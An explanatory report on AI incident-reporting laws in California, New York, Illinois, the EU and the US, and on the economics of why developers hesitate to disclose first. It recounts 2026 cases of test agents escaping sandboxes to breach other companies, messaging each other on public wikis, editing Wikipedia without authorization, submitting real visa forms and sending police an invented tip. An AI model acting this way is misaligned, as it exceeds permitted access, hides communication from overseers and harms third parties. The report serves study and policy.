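# Mandatory incident reporting by frontier AI developers: what must be reported, to whom, and why firms hesitate to go first

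## What incident reporting is and which laws now require it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) when the agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report to the state, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

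An incident report is a developer's account, given to someone outside the firm, of something that has gone seriously wrong with one of its AI models. Until recently, these reports were voluntary. California became the first US state to require them when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a broader bill that would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. New York and Illinois have since followed California. The European Union's AI Act has its own reporting requirement, but the US Congress has not enacted one. The state laws apply to a *frontier developer*, meaning a firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place extra duties on a *large frontier developer*, whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

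### What a report is for

The most urgent use of a report is to warn people. If an agent still has unauthorized access to another company's servers, or a model has helped someone prepare a chemical attack, the police and the people in danger need to know within hours. Lawmakers in all three states therefore added a separate, much faster notice for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

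A report also lets others learn from the failure. Rival developers run similar models in similar test environments, so a hole that one firm's agents found may well exist elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that neither experts nor politicians yet agree on how dangerous these systems are, and that real incidents offer a way to settle some of those disputes. But these lessons depend on details that a date and a paragraph of summary leave out. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behavior before.

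Incident reporting also helps hold developers accountable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now law, opens with findings, including that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. A framework is a set of promises, and an incident is often the first chance for an outsider to compare those promises with what the firm did.

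Finally, governments need facts that only developers hold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that legislates early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. The report presents SB 53 mainly as a way out of this dilemma, because the law makes firms hand over evidence that can inform later policy. Governments most need this evidence for models that nobody outside the firm can use. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to stay ahead of the public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards.

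These purposes call for different kinds of law. Confidentiality helps firms learn from one another's mistakes, since a candid account of a firm's mistakes is also the best evidence against it. If an engineer wrote that the team saw odd network traffic six weeks earlier and carried on, every other laboratory would benefit from reading it, but the firm's lawyers would want it deleted. Publicity helps accountability, because customers, investors and voters cannot respond to an event they never hear of. Warnings are more useful when they come quickly, but quick reports are less complete. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a full report once the firm has dealt with the emergency.

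California keeps incident reports to Cal OES confidential, exempting them from the state's public records law on the ground that they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information. This confidentiality is in tension with the Legislature's own finding that mandatory reporting should inform "the government and the public" in a timely way. It also may not do much to hide firms' identities, because so few developers cross the threshold that anyone who follows the news could probably guess which one an anonymized entry describes.

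Secrecy may not always help people learn from incidents. Arnold and Llerena accept that firms need their trade secrets protected, but they point out that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, who debated it in public within days. A confidential report to a state emergency office would not have prompted that debate, but it might have included details that OpenAI would never put in a blog post. Whether the confidential report would have been more useful probably depends on how much expertise the office has and whether it shares what it learns.

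### Incidents, near misses and findings

An *incident*, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which an AI model caused or contributed to harm, or in which a control against such harm failed. Each legal definition covers only part of this. The three state laws use the term *critical safety incident*, which has four categories, and the EU AI Act uses *serious incident*. US federal guidance of October 2026 introduced a third term, the *SI control incident*. SI stands for "super intelligence", federal agencies' current term for the most advanced AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines it as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight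 their operator imposed.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused an incident or harm but did not. If OpenAI's monitoring had caught and stopped the agents while they were still probing for a way out, that would have been a near miss. The federal definition, as quoted in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, requires that the risk of an incident was imminent or at least reasonably foreseeable.

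A *dangerous capability finding* is a test result showing that a model could give material help towards severe harm. For example, a model might guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a pathogen during an evaluation. Such a finding differs from the previous two categories because nothing need have gone wrong. This makes it harder to decide whether a developer should have to report it than whether a developer should have to report an escape.

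The *trigger* is the event or finding that starts the duty to report under a given rule, and the *recipient* is the body or person to whom the report must go. Even a serious event may not trigger a duty to report. The Hugging Face attack fits the federal description of a control incident well, since OpenAI had asked its agents to solve hacking exercises, not to break into another company. But Cal OES concluded that it was not a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require specific kinds of actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack satisfied every element of the fourth, which concerns deception by the model.

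The *first mover* is the developer that reports an incident before its competitors do. Arnold and Llerena observe that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, firms that offer information will face more scrutiny than firms that cooperate less. Outsiders can't distinguish a firm that withholds reports from one that has nothing to report.

### Telling an authority, the public, the victim or a rival

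People often use "disclosure" for four different acts, and a law can require one of them without the others.

A report to an authority may never become public. Developers and members of the public can submit confidential incident reports through a Cal OES portal, described on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that notifying Cal OES is not the same as informing the public, and that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches but has no similar rule for escaped AI agents. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack even though, on the state's reading, SB 53 did not require the company to report it. Conversely, a developer could file a report that SB 53 does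 require, and the public might learn nothing about it beyond a line in a yearly summary.

Notice to a victim is narrower and often more useful. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so the company that most needed a warning did not get one in time. SB 53 requires developers to notify an authority, which may or may not contact the victim, but it does not require them to notify an injured third party. Occasionally the authority is also the victim. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model under test at the developer Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. Anthropic then told the government, which was the injured party.

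The fourth act, sharing among competitors, is the most direct way for developers to learn from each other's incidents, but SB 53 does not provide for it. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. That list omits rival developers, whose systems are the most likely to have the same flaw. The federal practices also distinguish between recipients, with separate steps for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

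### The rules in December 2026

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, but there is little public evidence of how it has worked. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, and the state opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. From January 1, 2027, developers must report incidents to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Accounts differ on which developers must report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the whole law as covering only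 large frontier developers, while the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists each duty separately and assigns incident reporting to frontier developers generally. The second account is more careful and matches California's arrangement.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Some duties start a year later, but law firms differ on which ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the outside audit among the delayed duties, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, adds transparency reports. Neither includes incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does, in one sentence that dates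 a list of duties to January 1, 2028. But that list also includes the ownership disclosure statement, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates to January 2027, so the later date cannot be right for everything on it. January 2027 is the better-supported start date for incident reporting and the only safe one for a developer to plan around.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Providers may sign the Code of Practice to show compliance. The Code adds reporting deadlines that vary with severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes in its comparison of frontier AI rules.

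The US federal government has issued both demands and advice on incident reporting. Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for it. The task force is not a regulator, and no AI incident statute backs its demand. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA released joint incident practices, which are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies also remind operators of legal duties they may already have, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. An agent's attack on a company could therefore fall under general cybersecurity law even where no AI law applies.

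| Rule | Status | Covered firms | Event | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | California Legislature |
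| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | National Law Review; Infobae; The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Skadden; Latham & Watkins |
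| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; tiered by severity in the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Act as adopted, Articles 55, 101 and 113; CSIS |
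| US federal law | No binding AI incident statute; voluntary practices since October 2026 | Organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | Specialist centers at NIST and NSA | None in statute | None | NIST, NSA and CISA; The Vanguard USA |

Because the three states define a critical safety incident identically, a single event at a developer active in all of them will trigger three reporting deadlines in 2027, and in practice the developer will have to work to the 72-hour limit. The new laws don't require reports of events outside the shared definition. If the Hugging Face attack had happened in January 2027, New York and Illinois would have added recipients and a shorter deadline for any required report, but it would have been just as doubtful whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident.

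SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then choose to follow that instead. A developer that does so violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so voluntary guidance could become binding. The October practices seem a poor candidate as they stand, because their definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an operator or an attacker directed, whereas SB 53 also covers catastrophic harm that people cause with a model's help.

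## Why a developer may hesitate to report first

A developer that reports an incident faces several disadvantages, only one of which is caused by its rivals' silence. A rule that makes every developer report can remove that one while leaving the others roughly unchanged.

### The costs of a report

Lawyers probably worry most about lawsuits. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that plaintiffs must establish a harm to win damages under tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and that a record of incidents is a record of harms. Plaintiffs may be able to demand that record in a lawsuit. McGregor thinks the danger is growing, and cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving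 AI, hoping companies would contribute to it. But eight years later, he advises them to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability.

A report can also prompt an investigation. An authority that learns of one escaped agent will want to know about earlier escapes and whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Even if the investigators find no violation, they will take up the time of engineers who should be fixing the fault.

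A developer that reports an incident may also lose customers. A bank choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one whose developer has never reported an incident, even if that developer has had incidents and not disclosed them.

A developer may also hesitate because a report could leak know-how to competitors. Darrough (1993) describes how details about a new product inform a firm's shareholders but may also help its competitors, a drawback that economists call a "proprietary cost". Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, include logs of real incidents in the information that competitors could exploit. They suggest that a report describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. This works well when a person has misused a model, but less well when an agent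 has escaped, because the agent's training may explain the escape.

The last risk is being singled out. Kolt and colleagues list it separately from the others and say a developer may hold back unless it has some assurance that its competitors will take part and expose themselves to the same risks. Any report can lead to lawsuits, investigations, lost customers and leaked know-how, but a developer is singled out only when rivals with similar incidents stay silent. Much of the harm comes from increasing the other risks, since customers can then move to an apparently safer firm and investigators have only one developer to investigate.

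The developer already knows most of what its report contains, so the main benefit goes to its rivals and the public, who don't pay for the information.

### A worked example

Suppose five developers have each hidden a similar incident. The numbers here are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Each report is worth 3 to each of the other four developers. A developer that reports alone bears a cost of 10. If all five report, each bears a cost of only 2, because nobody stands out. Of the lone developer's 10, then, 2 is the cost any reporting developer bears, and 8 is the cost of being singled out.

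| What one developer does | Its result if the other four stay silent | Its result if the other four report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | −10 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 12 |
| Stays silent, and silence among reporters costs 5 in suspicion | 0 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Stays silent, with an expected penalty of pF and no suspicion | −pF | 12 − pF |

If all five developers stay silent, each gets 0. If all five report, each gains 12 from the other four reports, loses 2 and ends up with 10. But a developer that stays silent while the other four report ends up with 12. A developer that reports alone ends up with −10, when staying silent would have left it at 0. So each developer does better by staying silent whatever the others do, and all five end up with 0 when they could have had 10, which is a collective-action problem. Even a lone report would leave the group better off, since the reporter loses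 10 and the other four gain 12 between them.

The value of the lessons does not affect the developer's choice, because the developer receives its rivals' reports whether or not it files its own. Raising the value of each report from 3 to 30 would increase the industry's loss when a developer stays silent, but it would not give the developer any more reason to report. Telling a self-interested developer how much the industry could learn will therefore not persuade it to report.

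Kolt and colleagues propose to change this by sharing reports only with developers that contribute their own. In the example, a silent developer would then get 0 instead of 12 when the others report, so it would do better to report and get 10. The proposal doesn't help the developer that reports first, because there are no other reports to withhold from its silent rivals. It could also be dangerous, because a developer that refuses to contribute would keep running systems with a flaw that everyone else knows about.

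Suspicion can have a similar effect. Suppose customers and officials notice that four developers have reported incidents and the fifth hasn't, and their suspicion lowers the fifth developer's payoff by 5. It now gets 7 by staying silent, less than the 10 it would get by reporting. Reporting by all five is now stable, since no developer gains by dropping out. But silence by all five is also stable, because a developer that reports alone still loses 10, and nobody has a particular reason to suspect any one firm when all five are silent.

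Each developer's choice then depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a developer believes that either all four rivals will report or none will. With the suspicion cost of 5, reporting is the better choice only if it puts the chance that they all report above 10/13, or about 77%.

A law can fine developers that hide incidents. If *p* is the chance that an authority detects a hidden incident and *F* is the fine, the expected penalty for silence is *pF*. The following comparison leaves out suspicion. A developer that expects its rivals to stay silent would lose 10 by reporting, so *pF* must exceed 10 to change its mind. One that expects its rivals to report saves only 2 by staying silent, so *pF* need only exceed 2. If the authority detects one hidden incident in ten, the fine must exceed 100 in the first case and 20 in the second.

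When developers expect their rivals to stay silent, the authority must be good enough at finding hidden incidents, and the fine large enough, to outweigh the whole loss from reporting alone. When they expect their rivals to report, each is already nearly willing to do so. They then mainly need a credible common rule that applies to all five from the same date and leaves little room for argument about which incidents count, and a modest penalty closes the remaining gap. If the loss from suspicion is 5, no penalty is needed in this second case, but breaking a general silence still requires a penalty of 10.

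Penalties between these thresholds still help, because they reduce how confident a developer must be that its rivals will report. With a suspicion cost of 5 and an expected penalty of 4, reporting is the better choice if the developer thinks the others are more than 46% likely to report, down from 77%.

In practice, though, enforcement and credibility are hard to separate, because a developer's confidence that its rivals will report depends partly on whether it thinks they fear getting caught. If a hidden incident comes to light and the authority does nothing, every developer will become less confident that the others are reporting.

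Developers could also create a penalty for themselves. Kolt and colleagues suggest that each developer pay a sum in advance and get it back in installments as long as it takes part in good faith. The money a silent developer would forfeit serves as *F*. Developers can agree to such a scheme more easily before anyone knows which of them will have the first serious incident, but someone still has to detect hidden incidents.

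### Whether silence gives a developer away

The suspicion cost of 5 was an assumption. Economists have studied whether people think worse of a firm for staying silent, and the earliest models suggest that they should, as much as possible.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, so the seller does best by giving the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist.

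Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, shows how the process unfolds among many people. In the example, students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The average among the rest is 2.9, so any student above 2.9 now gains by revealing. When those students reveal theirs, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, and everyone above that gains by revealing too. This continues until silence implies that a student has the lowest possible grade. Economists call the process *unravelling*.

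Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman whose buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. If this result applied to AI incidents, staying silent would hurt a developer as much as reporting the incident, and a reporting law would add little to a law against lying.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In Grossman's model, disclosures are true and free to make and check, and buyers know that the seller knows how many apples there are. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

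Frontier AI doesn't fit these assumptions well. Reporting is costly, for all the reasons above, and cost alone stops the unravelling before it is complete. In a model from Verrecchia (1983), which Smith's notes include, a firm discloses only if the gain in its price covers a fixed cost. In the apple example, if every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and disclosure costs as much as 10 apples, the seller will leave any box with fewer than 20 apples unlabelled. Smith adds that disclosure doesn't raise the seller's price on average in this model, so the seller would rather commit to never disclosing. Society may still be better off with disclosure if other firms benefit from the information.

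Reports are also difficult to check. The developer holds the logs, so an outsider who reads that an agent was stopped within an hour usually cannot confirm it. Outsiders can also absorb only so much information. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's many facts, the salesman can pick the most favorable ones. A developer that publishes hundreds of pages about safety can similarly choose what to include, which is one reason for a law to specify the events that developers must report.

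The assumption that fails most badly is that outsiders know there is something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. In Smith's account of the model, the manager may have no information and, if so, can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise conclude that firms will disclose only part of what they know, because investors can't tell whether a silent firm has no information or is hiding bad news.

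A little doubt is enough to produce this effect. In the apple example, if there is a 10% chance that the seller never counted, Smith's formula implies that a seller who did count will hide any number below about 24. The cutoff rises to about 41 if the chance is 50%, and it is still about 9 if the chance is only 1%. Buyers still mark down an unlabelled box, but they can't mark it down to nothing, because some unlabelled boxes belong to sellers who don't know the number.

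Developers can be in that position too. For the first few days, OpenAI was silent about the Hugging Face attack because it did not know. Dye's model therefore describes the problem much better than Grossman's or Milgrom's. Even so, it may predict more disclosure of incidents than would happen. In Dye's model, firms with good news can prove it, and their disclosures start the unravelling. For a developer, good news means having had no incidents, which it can't prove by publishing a statement. The safest developers therefore have no way to set themselves apart, and the unravelling has no obvious starting point. An outside audit could provide one, but only if the auditors can see enough of the developer's records to notice what is missing.

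This gives regulators a reason to work on detection. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. But detection alone may not be enough. Ebert and Schneider (2017) consider investors who, when they catch a firm withholding, also learn what it was hiding. They then price the firm at its actual value, as they would have if it had disclosed. Being caught leaves the firm no worse off than disclosing would have, so it may as well withhold and hope to go undetected. A developer will prefer reporting only if detection brings a penalty beyond the reputational damage from the incident itself.

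A reporting law could also discourage developers from looking for incidents if it punishes only those that knew about an incident and failed to report it. A firm with poor monitoring would find fewer incidents to report and face less risk of punishment. Kolt and colleagues warn of a similar effect in safety testing, where a duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

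### What one report does to the others

The first report may change what outsiders think of other firms. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to Third World countries. Other waste management firms did the same after Chambers Development wrote off the costs of its waste disposal arrangements. A plausible explanation is that investors knew these firms were in the same business and began to wonder about the ones that had said nothing.

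Frontier developers also have a lot in common, so suspicion might do them almost no harm before the first report but much more soon afterwards. That would be good for the industry as a whole but little comfort to the first developer to report, which bears the full harm of reporting before any suspicion falls on its rivals. Two episodes are also thin evidence, and banks and waste firms already had to publish audited accounts, whereas nobody audits a list of AI incidents in the same way.

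A report could also have the opposite effect. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who each decide how much to reveal to the same audience. Under some conditions, each party reveals more if the others do when concealment is costly, but less if the others reveal more when disclosure is costly. In the second case, a developer might reason that OpenAI has already disclosed the flaw and that a second report would add little. A penalty for hiding incidents makes concealment costly, so besides deterring each developer directly, it could make developers more likely to report when others do.

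How much a report hurts the firm that files it, relative to its rivals, depends on whether readers think the problem is specific to that firm. Smith distinguishes information about one firm from information about a whole market. OpenAI's competitors gain if readers conclude that it built a careless test environment, but every developer has a problem if readers conclude that agents of this kind tend to break out of test environments. The first firm to report would rather readers see a problem with all such agents, while its silent rivals would rather they blame that firm, so even an honest report may start an argument about whose failure it was.

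### Sharing security information among rivals

Two models of computer security deal more directly with firms that could help each other. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) assumes that what one firm learns about security is useful to the others. Sharing can then benefit every firm by letting it reach a given level of security for less money. But without a further incentive, each firm tries to use the others' knowledge while sharing none of its own, and the arrangement breaks down. The assumption fits frontier developers because they have problems in common, and the result matches the five-developer example. However, the model is mainly about free-riding on security spending, and an incident report brings lawsuits and bad publicity that a security tip does not.

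*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds price competition. In its model, sharing information leads firms to spend more on security, and vice versa. Sharing is also more valuable for larger firms and for firms whose products are closer substitutes. Frontier developers are large and sell similar products, so the model suggests that sharing would be relatively valuable to them, even though they compete fiercely. But similar products also make it easy for customers to leave the one developer that has admitted an incident. The model applies best to confidential sharing, where customers don't find out who had the problem.

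Developers already share some information confidentially. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum, an industry body to which all six belong, added legal protections for intellectual property and antitrust compliance. It says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. The agreement shows that rivals will share some things without a legal duty, but it has no separate category for a developer's own incidents. A developer would also find it much more embarrassing to tell competitors that its agents attacked another company than to tell them about a new way to trick a model.

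The Forum also argues against broad mandates, warning that companies will share less with each other if taking part in voluntary sharing could trigger a duty to report to the government. It prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels and limit mandatory reporting to precisely defined incidents. This concern is reasonable, though it comes from the companies that would have to report. It is strongest where the law is vague about what triggers the duty. If the law clearly defines which events count, a developer can discuss everything else with its rivals without wondering whether it has created a new obligation.

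### The case for going first

The example leaves out anything the first developer to report might gain. If candor earns it the trust of customers and officials, the net cost of reporting alone could be well below 10. Suppose this trust is worth 6. The net cost is then 4, and an expected penalty just above 4 is enough to make the developer report even if it expects no rival to do so. If the trust is worth more than 10, no penalty is needed.

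Some evidence for this comes from ordinary companies. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and more often than the standard models can explain. The models may fall short because they assume managers care only about the short-term share price. A manager who discloses bad news may build a reputation for being forthcoming, which makes people more willing to believe good news later. Managers may also fear lawsuits over late disclosure, so some of these disclosures may not be attempts to build trust.

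Reputation should matter to frontier developers, because they deal repeatedly with the same governments and large customers and constantly ask them to accept safety claims they can't check. McGregor argues that systems are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the most effective way for companies to measure and support that claim. A developer also loses less by reporting an incident that is likely to come out anyway. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not count on keeping it secret. An escape that harms nobody outside the firm is much more likely to stay secret, so the reason to report it has to come more from the prospect of winning trust.

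Going first may also help a developer shape the rules. Lawmakers have few real incidents to study, so a detailed public account could influence what they consider a reportable incident. The Frontier Model Forum wants the firms that will have to report to have a say in the definitions, and officials have more reason to listen to a firm that has already been open with them. A developer that reports voluntarily also has a commercial reason to support a mandate, because the law would put the same burden on its rivals. The risk for everyone else is that the developer will recommend definitions that suit its own systems.

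However, a mandate could weaken the reward for candor, because reporting would then mostly suggest that a developer is obeying the law rather than choosing to be open. Developers could still earn trust by reporting before the deadline or describing near misses that the law doesn't cover, but they would again be going first.

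## What happened to the developers that disclosed incidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their models had broken into or misused other organizations' computer systems during testing. If the five-developer example is right, the first to disclose should have suffered most. Later developers may have found it easier to disclose because they no longer stood out. OpenAI did attract the most scrutiny, but its incident was also the most alarming. Meta and Google came later but still waited for journalists to expose them.

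### The sequence of disclosures

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It had hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement, but did not yet know whose model was responsible. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these incidents, dates the end of the attack to July 13.

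OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of hacking skill, which they were taking with their usual refusals reduced (OpenAI, 2026). It said its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have announced the breach if Hugging Face had not spoken publicly. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar points out that, by OpenAI's own account, a team had already seen the models communicating without permission in late May but did not escalate it (Casar, 2026).

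Anthropic disclosed next, and neither a victim nor a journalist appears to have forced it to. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It notified the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April. In the most serious one, a model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

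All three incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, an outside company that checks models for dangerous hacking skills. Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and other developers had used Irregular too. In early August, OpenAI published its own incident from a test with Irregular, along with one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's agents had misbehaved between July 25 and 28, and AISI disclosed this a week later, on August 4. This was much faster than any of the developers' own disclosures except OpenAI's in July. AISI may have been able to disclose sooner because it had no product to protect.

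A journalist, Mann, made Meta's incident public on August 5. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who said that a Meta model had breached a company and changed its internal systems, again during a test with Irregular. Meta confirmed the breach the same day (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026) but would not tell NPR (2026) what the model had done after it got out.

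Google's three incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Google made sure the three affected companies knew, but said nothing publicly until September 18, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google said it had not disclosed the incidents publicly because the model had not damaged the companies. Google also said the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

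Anthropic's October disclosures came from a wider version of its July search. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company as saying it looked first for incidents as severe as the summer's, then for milder ones in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways. It found these cases in late September. In one, a model that could not load a practice government form found the real form online and submitted it. The State Department dated one of the 20 visa applications to May and the other 19 to August, and said it had processed none. In another case, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder.

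Anthropic contacted the State Department on October 8 and published its report the next day. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese account of *Washington Post* reporting, says the report appeared hours after Philadelphia police publicly criticized the company for telling them late. Anthropic conducted the search itself, but the police criticism may have led it to publish sooner.

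| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Who spoke first in public | What prompted the disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | July, ending July 13 | By July 21, with early signs in late May | Hugging Face, July 16 | The victim's announcement and OpenAI's own investigation | Hugging Face; OpenAI; Casar |
| Anthropic: three breaches | From April | July 24 | Anthropic, July 30 | An internal search after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic |
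| Meta: one breach | Unclear | Probably by late July, when Irregular notified developers | The Information, August 5 | A journalist | Mann; Sabin |
| Google: three breaches | May | Late July | *The Wall Street Journal*, September 18 | A journalist | Sabin; The Irish Times |
| Anthropic: visa forms, police tip and others | Known cases from May to August | Late September | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic, October 9 | An internal search, perhaps hastened by the police | 24h; PJ Media |

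No legal duty appears to have prompted any of these disclosures. California had decided that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, and the White House demanded immediate disclosure only after Anthropic came forward in October.

### How one announcement uncovered other incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the logs of 141,006 test runs for signs that its own models had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic says it began the review "in response to this incident", and it then urged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

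Google probably learned of its May incidents because OpenAI's publication had led Anthropic to review its own logs. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until that review. It told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular notified the other developers within days, which suggests that Anthropic's report prompted the notices. Irregular also ran its own investigation and might have found the open connection anyway, but it had missed it for at least three months.

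Other organizations began looking too. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks passing messages to each other on public wikis. Willison notes that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorized edits and heavy automated traffic from OpenAI's agents. The edits had begun in May.

Much of this value went to people other than OpenAI, as the worked example assumes, but the example leaves out the victims, who may have gained most. Two of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models had entered could start repairing the damage only because Anthropic had looked for it.

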